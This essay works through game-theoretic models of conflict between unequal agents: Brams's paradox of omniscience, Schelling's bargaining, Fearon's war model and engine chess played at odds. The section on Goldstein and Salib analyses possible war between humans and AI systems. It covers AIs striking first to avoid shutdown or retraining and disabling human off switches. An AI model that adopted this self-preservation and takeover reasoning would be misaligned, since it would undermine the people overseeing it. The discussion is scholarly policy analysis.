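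The paradox arises only if the ordinary driver knows about the other's foresight and the superior driver always makes the best reply to what he foresees. If everyone knew that the superior driver would drive on no matter what he foresaw, the ordinary driver would swerve.

The paradox of omniscience is also uncommon. In Brams's *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of the same book, it can occur in only six of the 78 games, Chicken and five others. In these games, the ordinary player gets his best outcome and the superior player does worse. Neither has an option that is best regardless of what the other does, so the foresight itself produces the result. In two further games, the ordinary player gets only his second-best outcome but still does better than the superior player. Both would prefer another outcome in those two games, but they cannot reach it when one is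 omniscient and the other knows it.

### A way out that changes the rules

Brams's solution is to let play continue after the first choices, which set only a starting position. Either player may then change their choice, the other may respond, and play goes on until the player whose turn it is prefers to stop. Brams later developed this idea into his "theory of moves."

Macmillan Learning's textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* applies the later version to Chicken. If the ordinary driver drives on and the superior driver swerves, they start at (2, 4). The superior driver can then switch to driving on, which takes them both to (1, 1). The ordinary driver prefers 2 to 1, so he swerves, and the superior driver stops there with 4. Standing firm therefore no longer wins the ordinary driver his best outcome. He can foresee this, so he does better to swerve first and settle for (3, 3). Neither driver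 will then leave (3, 3) to try for 4, because the other could use the same manoeuvre against him.

Brams's way out works only if the players can leave (1, 1) after entering it. According to the textbook, if the disaster is a nuclear war, nobody may survive to make the next move. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the disaster was a severe crisis, and the Soviet Union could still respond by withdrawing its missiles. Two drivers can use Brams's way out while they are some distance apart, but not after they have crashed.

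Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player chooses once and both choose at the same time. He seems right, since a player who gets a second move is playing a different game. He adds that other divine properties can also be liabilities in such games. But Brams's solution of allowing further moves still matters for the many real confrontations in which people can change their minds. Brams also describes a second paradox of omniscience, again in six games, which further moves may not resolve.

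Jordan thinks omniscience can be a handicap, but he also gives a case in which it helps. When two players each try to get the best outcome for the other, both can end up worse off. For example, two friends with one concert ticket might each stay home so the other can go. An omniscient friend would foresee this and use the ticket.

### Moving power

Brams also defines three kinds of power that work through a sequence of moves. He treats moving power and staying power as forms of omnipotence and connects threat power with immortality.

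A player with *moving power* can keep moving when the other player must eventually stop. The textbook illustrates this with a game called Success. Row chooses up or down, and Column chooses left or right. Each outcome is written as a pair of ranks, with Row's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | (2, 4) Column succeeds | (4, 2) Row succeeds |
| **Down** | (1, 1) Disaster | (3, 3) Compromise |

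Play can cycle around this table indefinitely. From (4, 2), Column moves left to (2, 4), Row moves down to (1, 1), Column moves right to (3, 3), and Row moves up, back to (4, 2).

If Row has moving power, Column must eventually stop on Column's turn, at either (4, 2) or (1, 1). Column chooses (4, 2), which is Row's best outcome. If Column has the power instead, Row must stop at (2, 4) or (3, 3), and he chooses (3, 3). Each player therefore does better with moving power in this game, since Row gets 4 rather than 3 and Column gets 3 rather than 2.

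Row's stamina becomes useless after a small change to the game. If Column's two lowest ranks are swapped, disaster becomes (1, 2) and Row's success becomes (4, 1). Row can still force Column to stop first, but Column will now stop at (1, 2), Row's worst outcome. Row does better to stop at (3, 3) himself, which is also where he would end up if Column had moving power.

The textbook uses Success to model the biblical story of Samson and Delilah. Delilah is Row, and the game starts at (2, 4), where Samson is keeping the secret of his strength and Delilah has not yet started nagging him for it. She nags him, moving them to (1, 1), and he tells her, moving them to (3, 3). Samson's strength against the Philistines did not help him choose between being nagged and giving in. Moving power would not have helped him either, because he could not take the secret back once he had told it.

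### Staying power and threat power

A player with *staying power* can wait to choose until the other player has chosen, after which they take turns moving. For example, suppose a smuggler uses either the north or the south gate of a town, and a guard can watch only one. A guard with staying power can wait until the smuggler has chosen a gate before choosing which one to watch.

| | Smuggler goes north | Smuggler goes south |
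|---|---|---|
| **Guard goes north** | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| **Guard goes south** | (2, 3) | (3, 2) |

If the guard can wait, he catches the smuggler at the south gate. A smuggler who starts in the south finds the guard there and gains nothing by leaving, since the guard will follow him. If he starts in the north, the guard meets him there, he moves south, and the guard follows. The smuggler then stays because he would rather be caught in the south than in the north, so the result either way is (3, 2), with the guard's payoff listed first. If the smuggler can wait, similar reasoning leads to (2, 3), and he gets through the north gate while the guard watches the south. Each player therefore gets 3 when he has staying power and 2 when the other has it.

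*Threat power* is the ability to bear a bad outcome now for the sake of a better one later, so it matters when the players meet repeatedly. Suppose two ferry companies must decide each season whether to cut their fares, and they rank the outcomes as in Chicken, with cutting fares in place of driving on. If both cut, both lose money. One company has enough money to survive a season of losses, and it announces that it will cut its fares every year whatever its rival does. The rival may test this once. After that, it can get 2 by keeping its fares high or 1 by cutting them, so it keeps them high and the richer company gets 4 from then on. An immortal player would be especially good at this because it would always be there for the next season.

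Threat power can also be useful without favouring the player who has it. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation, which they rank 3, to mutual cheating, which they rank 2. A player with threat power can get the other to cooperate by threatening to answer cheating with cheating. The result is (3, 3) whichever player makes the threat.

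### Brams's count

Brams calls a power *effective* if the player who has it gets a better outcome than he would if his opponent had it. By this standard, threat power is effective for the ferry company but not in the Prisoners' Dilemma. At least one of the three powers is effective for the superior player in 26 of the 57 games of conflict, and none is in the other 31. In the closing chapter of *Superior Beings*, Brams divides those 31 into seven games in which both players end up with their second-best outcome and 24 that he calls undecidable or semi-undecidable. An ordinary player in an undecidable game cannot tell from the result whether his opponent was a superior being. Brams concludes that powerlessness is "more the rule than the exception" in these games.

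A superior player may still come out ahead in some of these 31 games out of 57, so they are not all wins for the weaker side. But he would have done so without superior power, because the outcome is the same whichever player has it or because both players prefer the same outcome. The test is also demanding, since it compares having a power with facing an opponent who has it, and so leaves out any benefit the two players share.

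The count also doesn't measure how often power is useless in real disputes, because it gives each of the 57 tables equal weight, and nobody has shown that real conflicts are spread evenly among them. It depends on the rules of play as well. Under the later rules in the textbook, play can cycle in only 36 of the 78 games, and moving power is undefined in both Chicken and the Prisoners' Dilemma. According to the textbook, there is no sure way to tell which rules or which kinds of power fit a given situation. The count does show that greater stamina, patience or freedom to wait need not change who gets what, even when the players disagree about the best outcome.

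### Winning by giving up options

The ordinary driver in Chicken wins because his opponent is certain to respond to what he does. A bargainer can sometimes gain a similar advantage by making it impossible or too damaging for himself to give way. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". He objected to the term "bargaining power" because it suggests that the advantage goes to whoever is cleverer, richer or stronger, when those qualities can be a handicap. A very reasonable negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one, and a threat of mutual destruction will not deter someone too unintelligent to understand it.

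In Schelling's main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would still gain by paying $19,000. So the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, he has to accept.

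To make every price above $16,000 a bad deal for the buyer, the penalty has to be at least $4,000, the difference between his limit and what the house is worth to him. With a penalty of $1,000, he would still be willing to pay up to $19,000.

Schelling described several ways this tactic can fail. If the seller does not know about the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility and gained nothing. An angry seller may refuse out of spite. The seller may also find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party would collect nothing. The seller can also commit himself first, for instance to $19,000. If both commit before hearing from each other, there is no sale.

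When two people bargain by letter, the one known to be unable to receive messages may have an advantage, since nothing the other writes can stop him from committing himself. The omniscient driver lacks this advantage because he always receives the message. Frankfurt's account of volitional necessity describes another way to be committed. Someone known to be incapable of betraying a friend doesn't need a $5,000 bet to make his refusal believable.

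The strong can use Schelling's tactic too, and a more capable agent will probably be better at binding itself and at undoing others' commitments. But the weaker side is sometimes already committed. Schelling's examples include union negotiators who have stirred up their members so much that they can no longer accept a low offer, and governments too weak to collect taxes, which may receive aid that others would refuse to a government able to help itself.

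### When the stronger agent can change the game

All these models give the players a fixed list of moves. Capability is largely skill at finding actions, and a player who can only swerve or drive on has little use for that skill. Without that restriction, a more capable driver might disable his opponent's car the night before or persuade him to settle the matter some other way.

A three-way duel shows how much one extra move can help. In the textbook's version, each of three perfect shots has one bullet and wants first to survive and second to have as few others survive as possible. If they must all fire at once and choose their targets at random, a given player survives only if the other two shoot each other, with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. If one player can instead go first and is allowed to fire into the air, she does so. Since she is no longer a threat, the other two shoot each other, and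 she is the only survivor.

Adding players can also hurt the strongest one. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes an earlier result that, in three-way duels between players of unequal accuracy, the worst shot has the best chance of surviving for many levels of skill, because the two better shots aim at each other. Brams's tables include only two players, so they cannot show this effect.

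The stronger agent could also hide its abilities. If the ordinary driver doesn't know about the foresight, he can no longer be sure that driving on is safe. The superior driver then gets 4 when his opponent swerves and 2 when his opponent drives on, and never crashes. Brams also finds that in certain games a superior being benefits from disguising its choices by acting arbitrarily. But concealment helps less with threats. If the ferry company hides its money, its rival has less reason to believe that the company can keep losing money, and the company may have to fight for several seasons to prove it.

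A stronger agent may also refuse to play. This helps only when staying out is better than losing. If everyone treats a driver who doesn't turn up as having swerved, the stronger driver gets a payoff of 2 by staying at home, and the weaker driver prevails.

These possibilities give some support to the view that the more capable agent gets its way, because an agent that can choose between many games, conceal what it knows and cancel its opponent's commitments will lose far less often than Brams's tables suggest. But it has to do these things in time, and if a weaker agent commits first or cannot be reached, the stronger agent's best reply may be to give way. The weaker agent can also try to change the game. The claim that a capable enough agent will always find a game it can win is uninformative unless it specifies which changes the stronger agent could make and what it would have to give up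 to make them. Schelling made a similar complaint about defining bargaining strength so that negotiations "are won by those who win".

The weaker side has the greatest advantage when the stronger side needs something only the weaker side can give. Schelling's buyer needs the seller to sign, and the bet works because both would rather have a sale than none. Someone who could seize the house at little cost would have no reason to care about the seller's commitments. If seizing it were costly or might fail, he would have to weigh that cost and risk against the seller's asking price.

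## How an advantage in strength turns into a chance of winning or a better settlement

A buyer who considers seizing Schelling's house instead of paying for it needs to know how likely he is to succeed. Economists describe such chances with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns each side's strength or effort into its chance of winning. *The theory of contests*, a survey, applies it to disputes over a piece of land, a state or a title of nobility. The parties' effort is what they spend on lawyers if they go to court, or on raising an army if they go to war.

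In the most common version, the ratio form, a side with strength *a* beats a side with strength *b* with probability

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The exponent *m* determines how much strength affects the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has an even chance regardless of strength. At m = 1, a side's chance equals its share of the total strength. As m grows, the stronger side becomes almost certain to win. The Elo formula for chess ratings has the same form, with strength on a logarithmic scale.

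| m | Chance of winning with a tenfold advantage | Advantage needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | about 9,800 times |
| 1 | 0.91 | 99 times |
| 2 | 0.99 | about 10 times |

If one side is ten times stronger, we therefore can't say much about the outcome until we know m. Luck, surprise and confusion lower m. We can estimate it for contests that have taken place many times, such as chess games, but we can only guess at it for a kind of conflict that has never happened.

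We can also choose a formula in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths instead of their ratio. If we set it so that a side with strength 10 beats a side with strength 1 about 99 per cent of the time, then a side with strength 100 beats one with strength 91 just as often. Under the ratio form with m = 1, the side with strength 100 would win only 52 per cent of the time. A side that makes no effort is certain to lose under the ratio form if its opponent makes any, but it keeps some chance under the difference form. The difference form is more realistic in this case if the attacker might get lost on the way.

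### Who has to win every time

Suppose a prisoner repeatedly tries to escape, and his jailer has a tenfold advantage at m = 1. The jailer stops any one attempt with probability 10/11, or about 0.91. If the attempts are independent, he stops ten in a row with probability (10/11)^10, or about 0.39. By the eighth attempt, the prisoner is more likely than not to have escaped. The jailer would stop all ten attempts about 90 per cent of the time at m = 2, but only about 6 per cent of the time at m = 0.5.

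The jailer does badly because he fails if the prisoner wins even once. But repetition helps the stronger side when the winner is whoever wins most of the contests. A side with a 0.91 chance of winning each game wins a best-of-three match about 98 per cent of the time and a best-of-five match more than 99 per cent.

The prisoner can also try again only if he survives his failures. If the jailer shoots anyone he catches escaping, the prisoner gets one attempt, with a 9 per cent chance of success. An agent that wants to keep an opponent under control indefinitely is in the jailer's position, while an agent willing and able to destroy its opponent may have to win only once. The attempts may not be independent, since the jailer can brick up each tunnel he finds and the prisoner can learn where the guards don't look.

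### Quality against numbers

The contest success function takes each side's strength as given. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of how the quality and number of fighters combine into the strength of an armed force. In his model of aimed fire, every fighter can shoot at any enemy, and each side loses fighters at a rate equal to the number of enemies times their quality, meaning the rate at which each enemy puts opponents out of action. If the sides have numbers A and B and qualities q and r, then qA² − rB² stays constant throughout the battle, and the side with the larger term wins. Strength is therefore quality times the *square* of numbers, which is known as Lanchester's square law. Numbers are squared because a larger force inflicts more damage and also has fewer enemy shooters for each of its members.

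Suppose 100 elite soldiers, each four times as effective as an ordinary one, meet 300 ordinary soldiers in the open. The elite force has a strength of 4 × 100² = 40,000 and the ordinary force has 300² = 90,000. The ordinary soldiers win with about 224 left, the square root of the difference. The elite force would be an even match for 200 ordinary soldiers. A tenfold advantage in effectiveness offsets a numerical disadvantage of only about 3.2 to one, and a force outnumbered ten to one needs a hundredfold advantage to be evenly matched.

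Skill can also help a force choose when to fight. If 100 soldiers meet 140 of the same quality, they lose, and the larger force has 98 left. But if they catch the 140 as two separate groups of 70, they beat the first with 71 left and the second with 14 left.

The square law fails when fighters can't all bring their weapons to bear. In a narrow pass where soldiers fight one on one, strength is quality times numbers, without the square. The 100 elite soldiers then beat the 300 ordinary ones and lose only 75. The square also drops out when each side fires blindly into an area, because a larger force offers more targets. The law leaves out troops who hide, run away or receive reinforcements. It also leaves out luck, so under it the stronger side always wins, however small its lead.

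### Why the poorer side often fights harder

So far we have assumed that each side uses everything it has. But agents decide how much to put into a conflict, and the weaker side may put in a larger share of its resources. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have good reason to invest relatively more in fighting.

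For example, suppose one side starts with 70 units of resources and the other with 30. Each spends some on fighting and puts the rest into production, and they divide the combined product in proportion to their fighting efforts (m = 1). Each side does best to spend 25 on fighting when the other does the same. They then split the remaining 50 evenly, so the richer side's lead disappears. The poorer side has spent 83 per cent of its resources on fighting and the richer side 36 per cent. The poorer side spends a larger share because most of the product it is competing for comes from the richer side, and it gives up little production of its own by fighting.

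If the sides start with 90 and 10 units, the poorer side puts all 10 into fighting and the richer side puts in about 22. The richer side still comes out ahead, but its lead shrinks from nine to one to about 2.2 to one.

The result no longer holds when fighting is decisive enough. In the same example, the richer side keeps its lead of nine to one at m = 3. At m = 4 the lead grows to nearly fourteen to one, because the poorer side has nothing more to add and the richer side's larger effort counts for much more. Hirshleifer likewise found that the richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough. He used the paradox to explain why political struggles often redistribute income from the rich to the poor.

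An advantage in skill is harder to offset than an advantage in wealth. If each side has 50 units and m is again 1, but one side is ten times as effective per unit spent on fighting, the less skilled side spends 38 units and the more skilled side spends 12. The more skilled side still gets 76 per cent of the product, compared with the 91 per cent it would get if both spent the same amount. All these examples assume that the weaker side survives to collect its share, which it won't if the stronger side can wipe it out.

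### Splitting the prize without a fight

In the 70-and-30 example, the two sides used up half of what they owned to arrive at an even split. If they had agreed on that split beforehand, each would have had 50 units instead of 25. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that, under very broad conditions, there are settlements that both states would prefer to a risky and costly war.

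Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. The stronger one would win a war with probability 0.9, and war would cost each side 0.1. The stronger state therefore expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from fighting, and the weaker one expects 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Any split that gives the stronger state between 0.8 and 1.0 leaves both at least as well off as war. These splits make up the *bargaining range*, and all but the two endpoints leave both states better off. The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. If the territory can't be divided, the two states could avoid the costs of war by drawing lots for it with the same odds, provided they trusted each other to accept the result.

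The weaker state can keep at most 0.2, which is its chance of winning plus the loss it can inflict on the stronger state. If it could inflict a loss of 0.3, it could keep up to 0.4 without becoming more likely to win. Bargaining, including the kind of commitments that Schelling described, determines where the settlement falls within the range. The stronger state gets most of what it wants without a battle, but it may have to leave the weaker state something.

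According to Fearon, only two main mechanisms can explain why rational states sometimes fight anyway: private information and commitment problems.

States have private information about their strength and resolve, so they may disagree about who would win. Suppose the stronger side puts its own chance of winning at 0.95, but the weaker side puts it at 0.6. If war would do each side harm worth 0.1 of the disputed prize, the stronger side won't accept less than 0.85 of the prize and the weaker side won't concede more than 0.7, so no split is better than war for both. They can't settle the disagreement just by telling each other what they know, because each has a reason to mislead the other. A weak state gains by seeming strong, and a state with a secret weapon may lose its advantage by revealing the weapon.

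A state can also choose to risk war. Suppose the stronger side doesn't know whether its opponent is feeble, which would make its chance of winning 0.9, or has hidden defences, which would make it 0.6. A feeble opponent would give up nearly everything, while a well-defended one would concede only 0.7 of what is at stake. If the stronger side asks for 0.7, it is certain to get it. If it asks for nearly everything, it gets nearly 1 from a feeble opponent and a war worth 0.5 against a well-defended one. It does better to ask for nearly everything if it thinks the probability that the opponent is feeble is more than about 40 per cent, even though this sometimes leads to war. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, report more generally that when the sides have different information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

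### Promises that the stronger side can later break

War can break out even if both sides know each side's chance of winning. Suppose an old power faces a rising one, and a prize worth 1 is at stake in each of two years. The old power would win a war this year with probability 0.6, but a war next year with probability only 0.1. A war costs each side 0.1, and the winner of a war this year takes both prizes.

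1. If the old power attacks now, it expects 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1.
2. If it keeps the peace, the rising power can give it at most the whole of this year's prize, which is 1.
3. Next year the rising power need give it nothing, because a war would then be worth only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to the old power.
4. Since 1.1 is more than 1, the old power attacks now.

Both would be better off if the old power received 0.6 in each year. But the old power knows that next year the rising power will be able to take everything and will have no reason to keep its word. This commitment problem disappears if the shift in power is smaller. If the old power would still have a 0.4 chance of winning next year, the rising power would have to leave it at least 0.3 then, and peace could be worth up to 1.3 to the old power.

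The side that is already weaker has a similar reason for distrust when the gap is growing fast. Suppose a strong agent would win a war with probability 0.9, with losses from fighting equal to 0.1 of the territory's value, and it promises to leave its neighbour 0.15 of the territory. It has no reason to break this promise today, since it keeps 0.85 and war would be worth 0.8. Next year its chance of winning rises to 0.99 and its losses from fighting fall to 0.02. War is then worth 0.97, more than the 0.85 it keeps under the promise. The neighbour can rely on the promise only if something else makes the agent keep it, such as an outside enforcer, the value of continued dealings, or the agent's own inability, like Luther's, to bring itself to break a promise.

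### Humans and AI systems in the bargaining model

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to a possible conflict between humanity and AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours and the ability to reason about our decisions. In his version, war destroys a share of the total resources. If it destroys 20 per cent and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 per cent from fighting and would prefer any peaceful share above that. If one side instead has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it expects 72 per cent from fighting, so it could accept a settlement that leaves the other side up to 28 per cent.

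Goldstein still thinks there is a significant chance of war, because the usual reasons bargaining fails would be especially strong here. Tests of AI systems measure, for example, the percentage of questions answered correctly, and nobody knows how to convert that into a chance of winning a war. There would be no earlier wars between humans and AI systems to learn from, and the two sides might analyse the evidence differently. People who think of AI systems as docile tools may also overestimate their own chances so badly that they see no need to bargain.

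The balance of power could also shift quickly. Goldstein expects AI systems to improve as developers use more data and computing power, perhaps in sudden jumps or by helping to improve themselves. Humans might then have reason to attack early, and AI systems that foresaw this might attack first. Some compromises would also shift power. Accepting an off switch would weaken AI systems in every later dispute, and humans would be weakened in the same way if they let AI systems improve themselves. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational agents may still be able to bargain reliably when power shifts gradually. The argument that shifting power would lead to war therefore depends a good deal on how sudden AI progress would be.

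Goldstein also worries that a war with an AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies often rely on *focal points*, options that stand out to both sides without discussion, such as stopping at a coastline or not using nuclear weapons. These limits work best when they apply equally to both sides. A promise to spare cities may mean little to an AI that has no cities of its own and whose data centres may be inside human cities.

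He suggests better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and a physical territory for AI systems, so that both sides would have borders to respect. Another idea is to make peace more valuable through trade, which *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops in detail.

The model has two players, humans and AIs, who can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the opponent. For humans, that includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. In each pair of payoffs, the first goes to humans and the second to AIs.

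| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | (1,000, 1,000) | (5,000, 0) |
| **Humans ignore** | (0, 5,000) | (3,000, 3,000) |

This is a Prisoners' Dilemma in which attacking takes the place of cheating, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which reflects the assumption that striking is better than being struck. Salib and Goldstein think current law makes such a situation likely. AI companies own their systems and have good reason to shut down or retrain one that pursues the wrong goals. A system that already expects to be shut down or retrained has nothing more to lose, so a threat to punish it for attacking would not deter it.

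They argue that a right not to be shut down would help little, because AIs couldn't trust humans to keep honouring it. Instead, they propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then trade repeatedly, for instance by exchanging computing power for a cancer cure. Each exchange would make both sides richer, and war would end all future exchanges. If trade raised the payoff from peace to, say, 8,000 each, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent.

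Peace would still not be certain, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights could help by showing each side that the other intends to cooperate. They acknowledge that other models, including Chicken, might fit the conflict better, and that different payoffs could change some of their results.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AIs could make credible commitments to one another that humans cannot make. This would help humans only if they could check the AIs' commitments themselves, and it would not make humans' own promises more believable.

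### When fighting costs almost nothing

An agent might be so superior that it could fight with almost no losses and gain almost nothing from trade. In the bargaining model, suppose it has a 0.999 chance of winning and fighting would make it lose the equivalent of 0.001 of whatever is in dispute. The weaker side can then keep at most 0.002 of the disputed good. When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter compared the dangers of AI to a hurricane or an asteroid. The commenter thought that working out how ants might negotiate with humans was only a small part of the ants' survival problem.

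Goldstein accepts much of this. He writes that models of strategic conflict do not apply to people who step on ant-hills, and he restricts his argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power. Salib and Goldstein also concede that cooperation would be impossible at the limit of AI power. They write that if the first AIs people consider for rights are already powerful enough to have no reason to cooperate, humans will die whether or not they grant those rights.

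But they argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to lose almost nothing by fighting. It would need weapons that defeated humanity quickly, left valuable resources intact and gave people no time to destroy those resources out of spite. Humans could also deliberately increase what the AI would lose, by preparing an off switch that works some of the time or a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips after an attack. If such a system had an even chance of working and would destroy a fifth of what the AI wanted, it would add 0.1 to the AI's expected loss from fighting. Humans could then keep up to about 0.1 instead of 0.002, even though their chance of winning had not changed. However, the AI would have to know about the system and be unable to disable it first, and a more capable AI would probably be better at disabling it.

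Their argument about trade relies on *comparative advantage*, which means being able to do a task while giving up less than someone else would. Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the taxes herself would cost Alice $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its computers, even if it could do this better itself, because it would rather use its chips to look for primes. The better it became at finding primes, the more primes it would give up by using its chips for anything else.

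This works only if the AI is short of something humans don't need. Humans can live without AI chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and let humans starve. They reply that a very powerful AI might solve its energy shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors, and then run short of chips instead.

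Even then, comparative advantage shows only that the AI does better by trading with humans than by leaving them alone. For the AI to prefer peace, trade must also be worth more to it than what it would gain by taking everything humans have, minus its losses in the fight. Alice hires Betty because she cannot take Betty's office and put a cheap machine in it that does the same work. An AI that could do this to us would compare the value of our labour with the value of the land, energy and materials we use, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that our labour would be worth more.

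## Chess, Go and poker between unequal players

In chess we can measure how far skill makes up for a lack of resources. A strong player can give a weaker one odds, which means removing some of his own pieces before the start to make the game even. Giving up a queen reduces a player's resources but not his skill, so an experimenter can vary either one separately. The score is indisputable, and the players can repeat the game hundreds of times. Experimenters can then express the results as a difference in Elo rating, where every 400 points multiplies the ratio of the players' expected scores by ten.

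### A king and pawns, then a missing queen

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel imagined playing chess as an unpractised amateur against a superintelligence a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem. The superintelligence has only its king and pawns. Hoel would win by trading piece for piece, because no clever move could save the other side. He thought intelligence often matters even less in more complicated games, where small disturbances grow and spoil predictions. In the computer war game StarCraft, he guessed, a 30-second head start would probably let great human players beat a superintelligence consistently.

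Hoel then described a game called "Conquer the World", in which a lone agent must subdue every nation without dying. He argued that no strategy wins it consistently, and asked how an agent that cannot predict next week's weather could conquer the planet. One reader replied that the agent would not need a forecast if its plan worked in any weather.

Hoel is right that no amount of skill can overcome some handicaps, such as having only a king and pawns, and few people would deny it. It is harder to say how large a handicap has to be before skill can't overcome it, and Hoel didn't test this by playing games.

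In 2023, the blogger titotal, who had a rating of about 1100, played Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3549, with some of the program's pieces removed. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* reports the results. With equal material, the Elo formula gives an 1100 player one chance in 1.3 million of winning. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With both bishops missing, titotal and Stockfish won two games each. With a rook missing, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw, and needed about 30 more to get a first win. With only a knight missing, titotal lost every game.

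The human's method was to avoid gross blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. On the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. At queen odds, the human starts with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30 per cent. Once both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the lead grows to 50 per cent, at 27 points to 18, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

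Rook odds were much harder for titotal than two-bishop odds, though the two handicaps differ by only one point under the standard piece values. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. By the time titotal could use the extra rook, Stockfish had often won back most of the material difference.

A handicap is also worth less to a player who can't exploit it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near International Master level, the title below grandmaster. Kaufman puts it at perhaps 600 points for a player rated 1800 and 50 for an average eight-year-old, who is likely to blunder a piece away soon anyway. As a child, titotal often lost to their father even when he played without his queen, although he was far weaker than Stockfish.

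titotal directed the experiment against an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity facing a superhuman AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster, and concluded that one cannot expect to win against a superior opponent. An amateur with an extra queen can expect to. That refutes anyone who thinks skill overcomes every handicap, but Stockfish was a poor choice for finding out how much skill *can* overcome.

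### Programs built to play from a lost position

Stockfish searches for the move that works best against perfect replies. When it starts a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so this standard barely distinguishes moves that are hard for the opponent to answer from easy ones. titotal suspected that a human grandmaster might do better by setting traps that amateurs fall into.

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program about as strong as Stockfish, set out to build an engine that did this. They began with "Contempt", a setting that makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, describes this version's match on 30 March 2024, in which it gave knight odds to grandmaster David Navara. The engine lost 3–7 in fast games, according to the Vietnamese news report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* (VnExpress).

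Contempt worked less well the fewer pieces the engine started with. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* explains that the neural network, which had learned from ordinary games, judged some positions as though its missing bishops were still on the board. The developers then trained networks on games in which one side starts with less material. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of one bot's online games, says the training opponents were networks that imitate human play.

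In December 2024 a version with this training gave knight odds to Awonder Liang and beat him 9.5–4.5 in fast games, VnExpress reports. Liang, rated 2687, was the highest-rated player on record to accept a knight from an engine, according to the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost to Leela in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. The scores were 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura drew a match of even faster games at queen odds.

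Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how much a program gains by planning for a fallible opponent. He had the chess program Leela play the same opponent repeatedly, starting each game without its queen, and varied Leela's search method and the number of positions it examined before each move.

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
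| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more calculation helped Leela only up to a point. After that, it found the refutations of its best traps and stopped setting them, even though its actual opponent would often have missed the refutations.

Joshi's method limits how well the simulated opponent plays. The program searches the opponent's possible replies as usual up to a small fixed number of visits, then freezes the share of visits each reply has received. After that, it models the opponent as choosing replies in those proportions, even if further search shows that some are blunders. The search for its own moves has no such limit. Joshi reports that the change gained Leela's odds bots about 150 rating points against people online.

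A strong agent's results from a bad starting position therefore depend heavily on whether it is built to exploit its opponent's mistakes. In the bottom row of Joshi's table, the two versions examined the same number of positions, but one won more than three times as often. titotal won nine out of ten games against a program that played as if titotal never made mistakes, so this result overstates how safe an extra queen makes an amateur.

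### Slow games and the Jerusalem match

People make fewer mistakes when they have time to check their moves. In January 2025, Leela gave knight odds to grandmaster Joel Benjamin in eight classical games. Benjamin had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Naphth, 2025) states that Leela would examine 20,000 positions per move. Benjamin, who was 60 and rated 2473, won 4.5–3.5. According to VnExpress, he won the first two games by locking the pawns into closed, symmetrical formations, which chess programs have long played poorly. He lost the fifth after a miscalculation and then played safely for draws.

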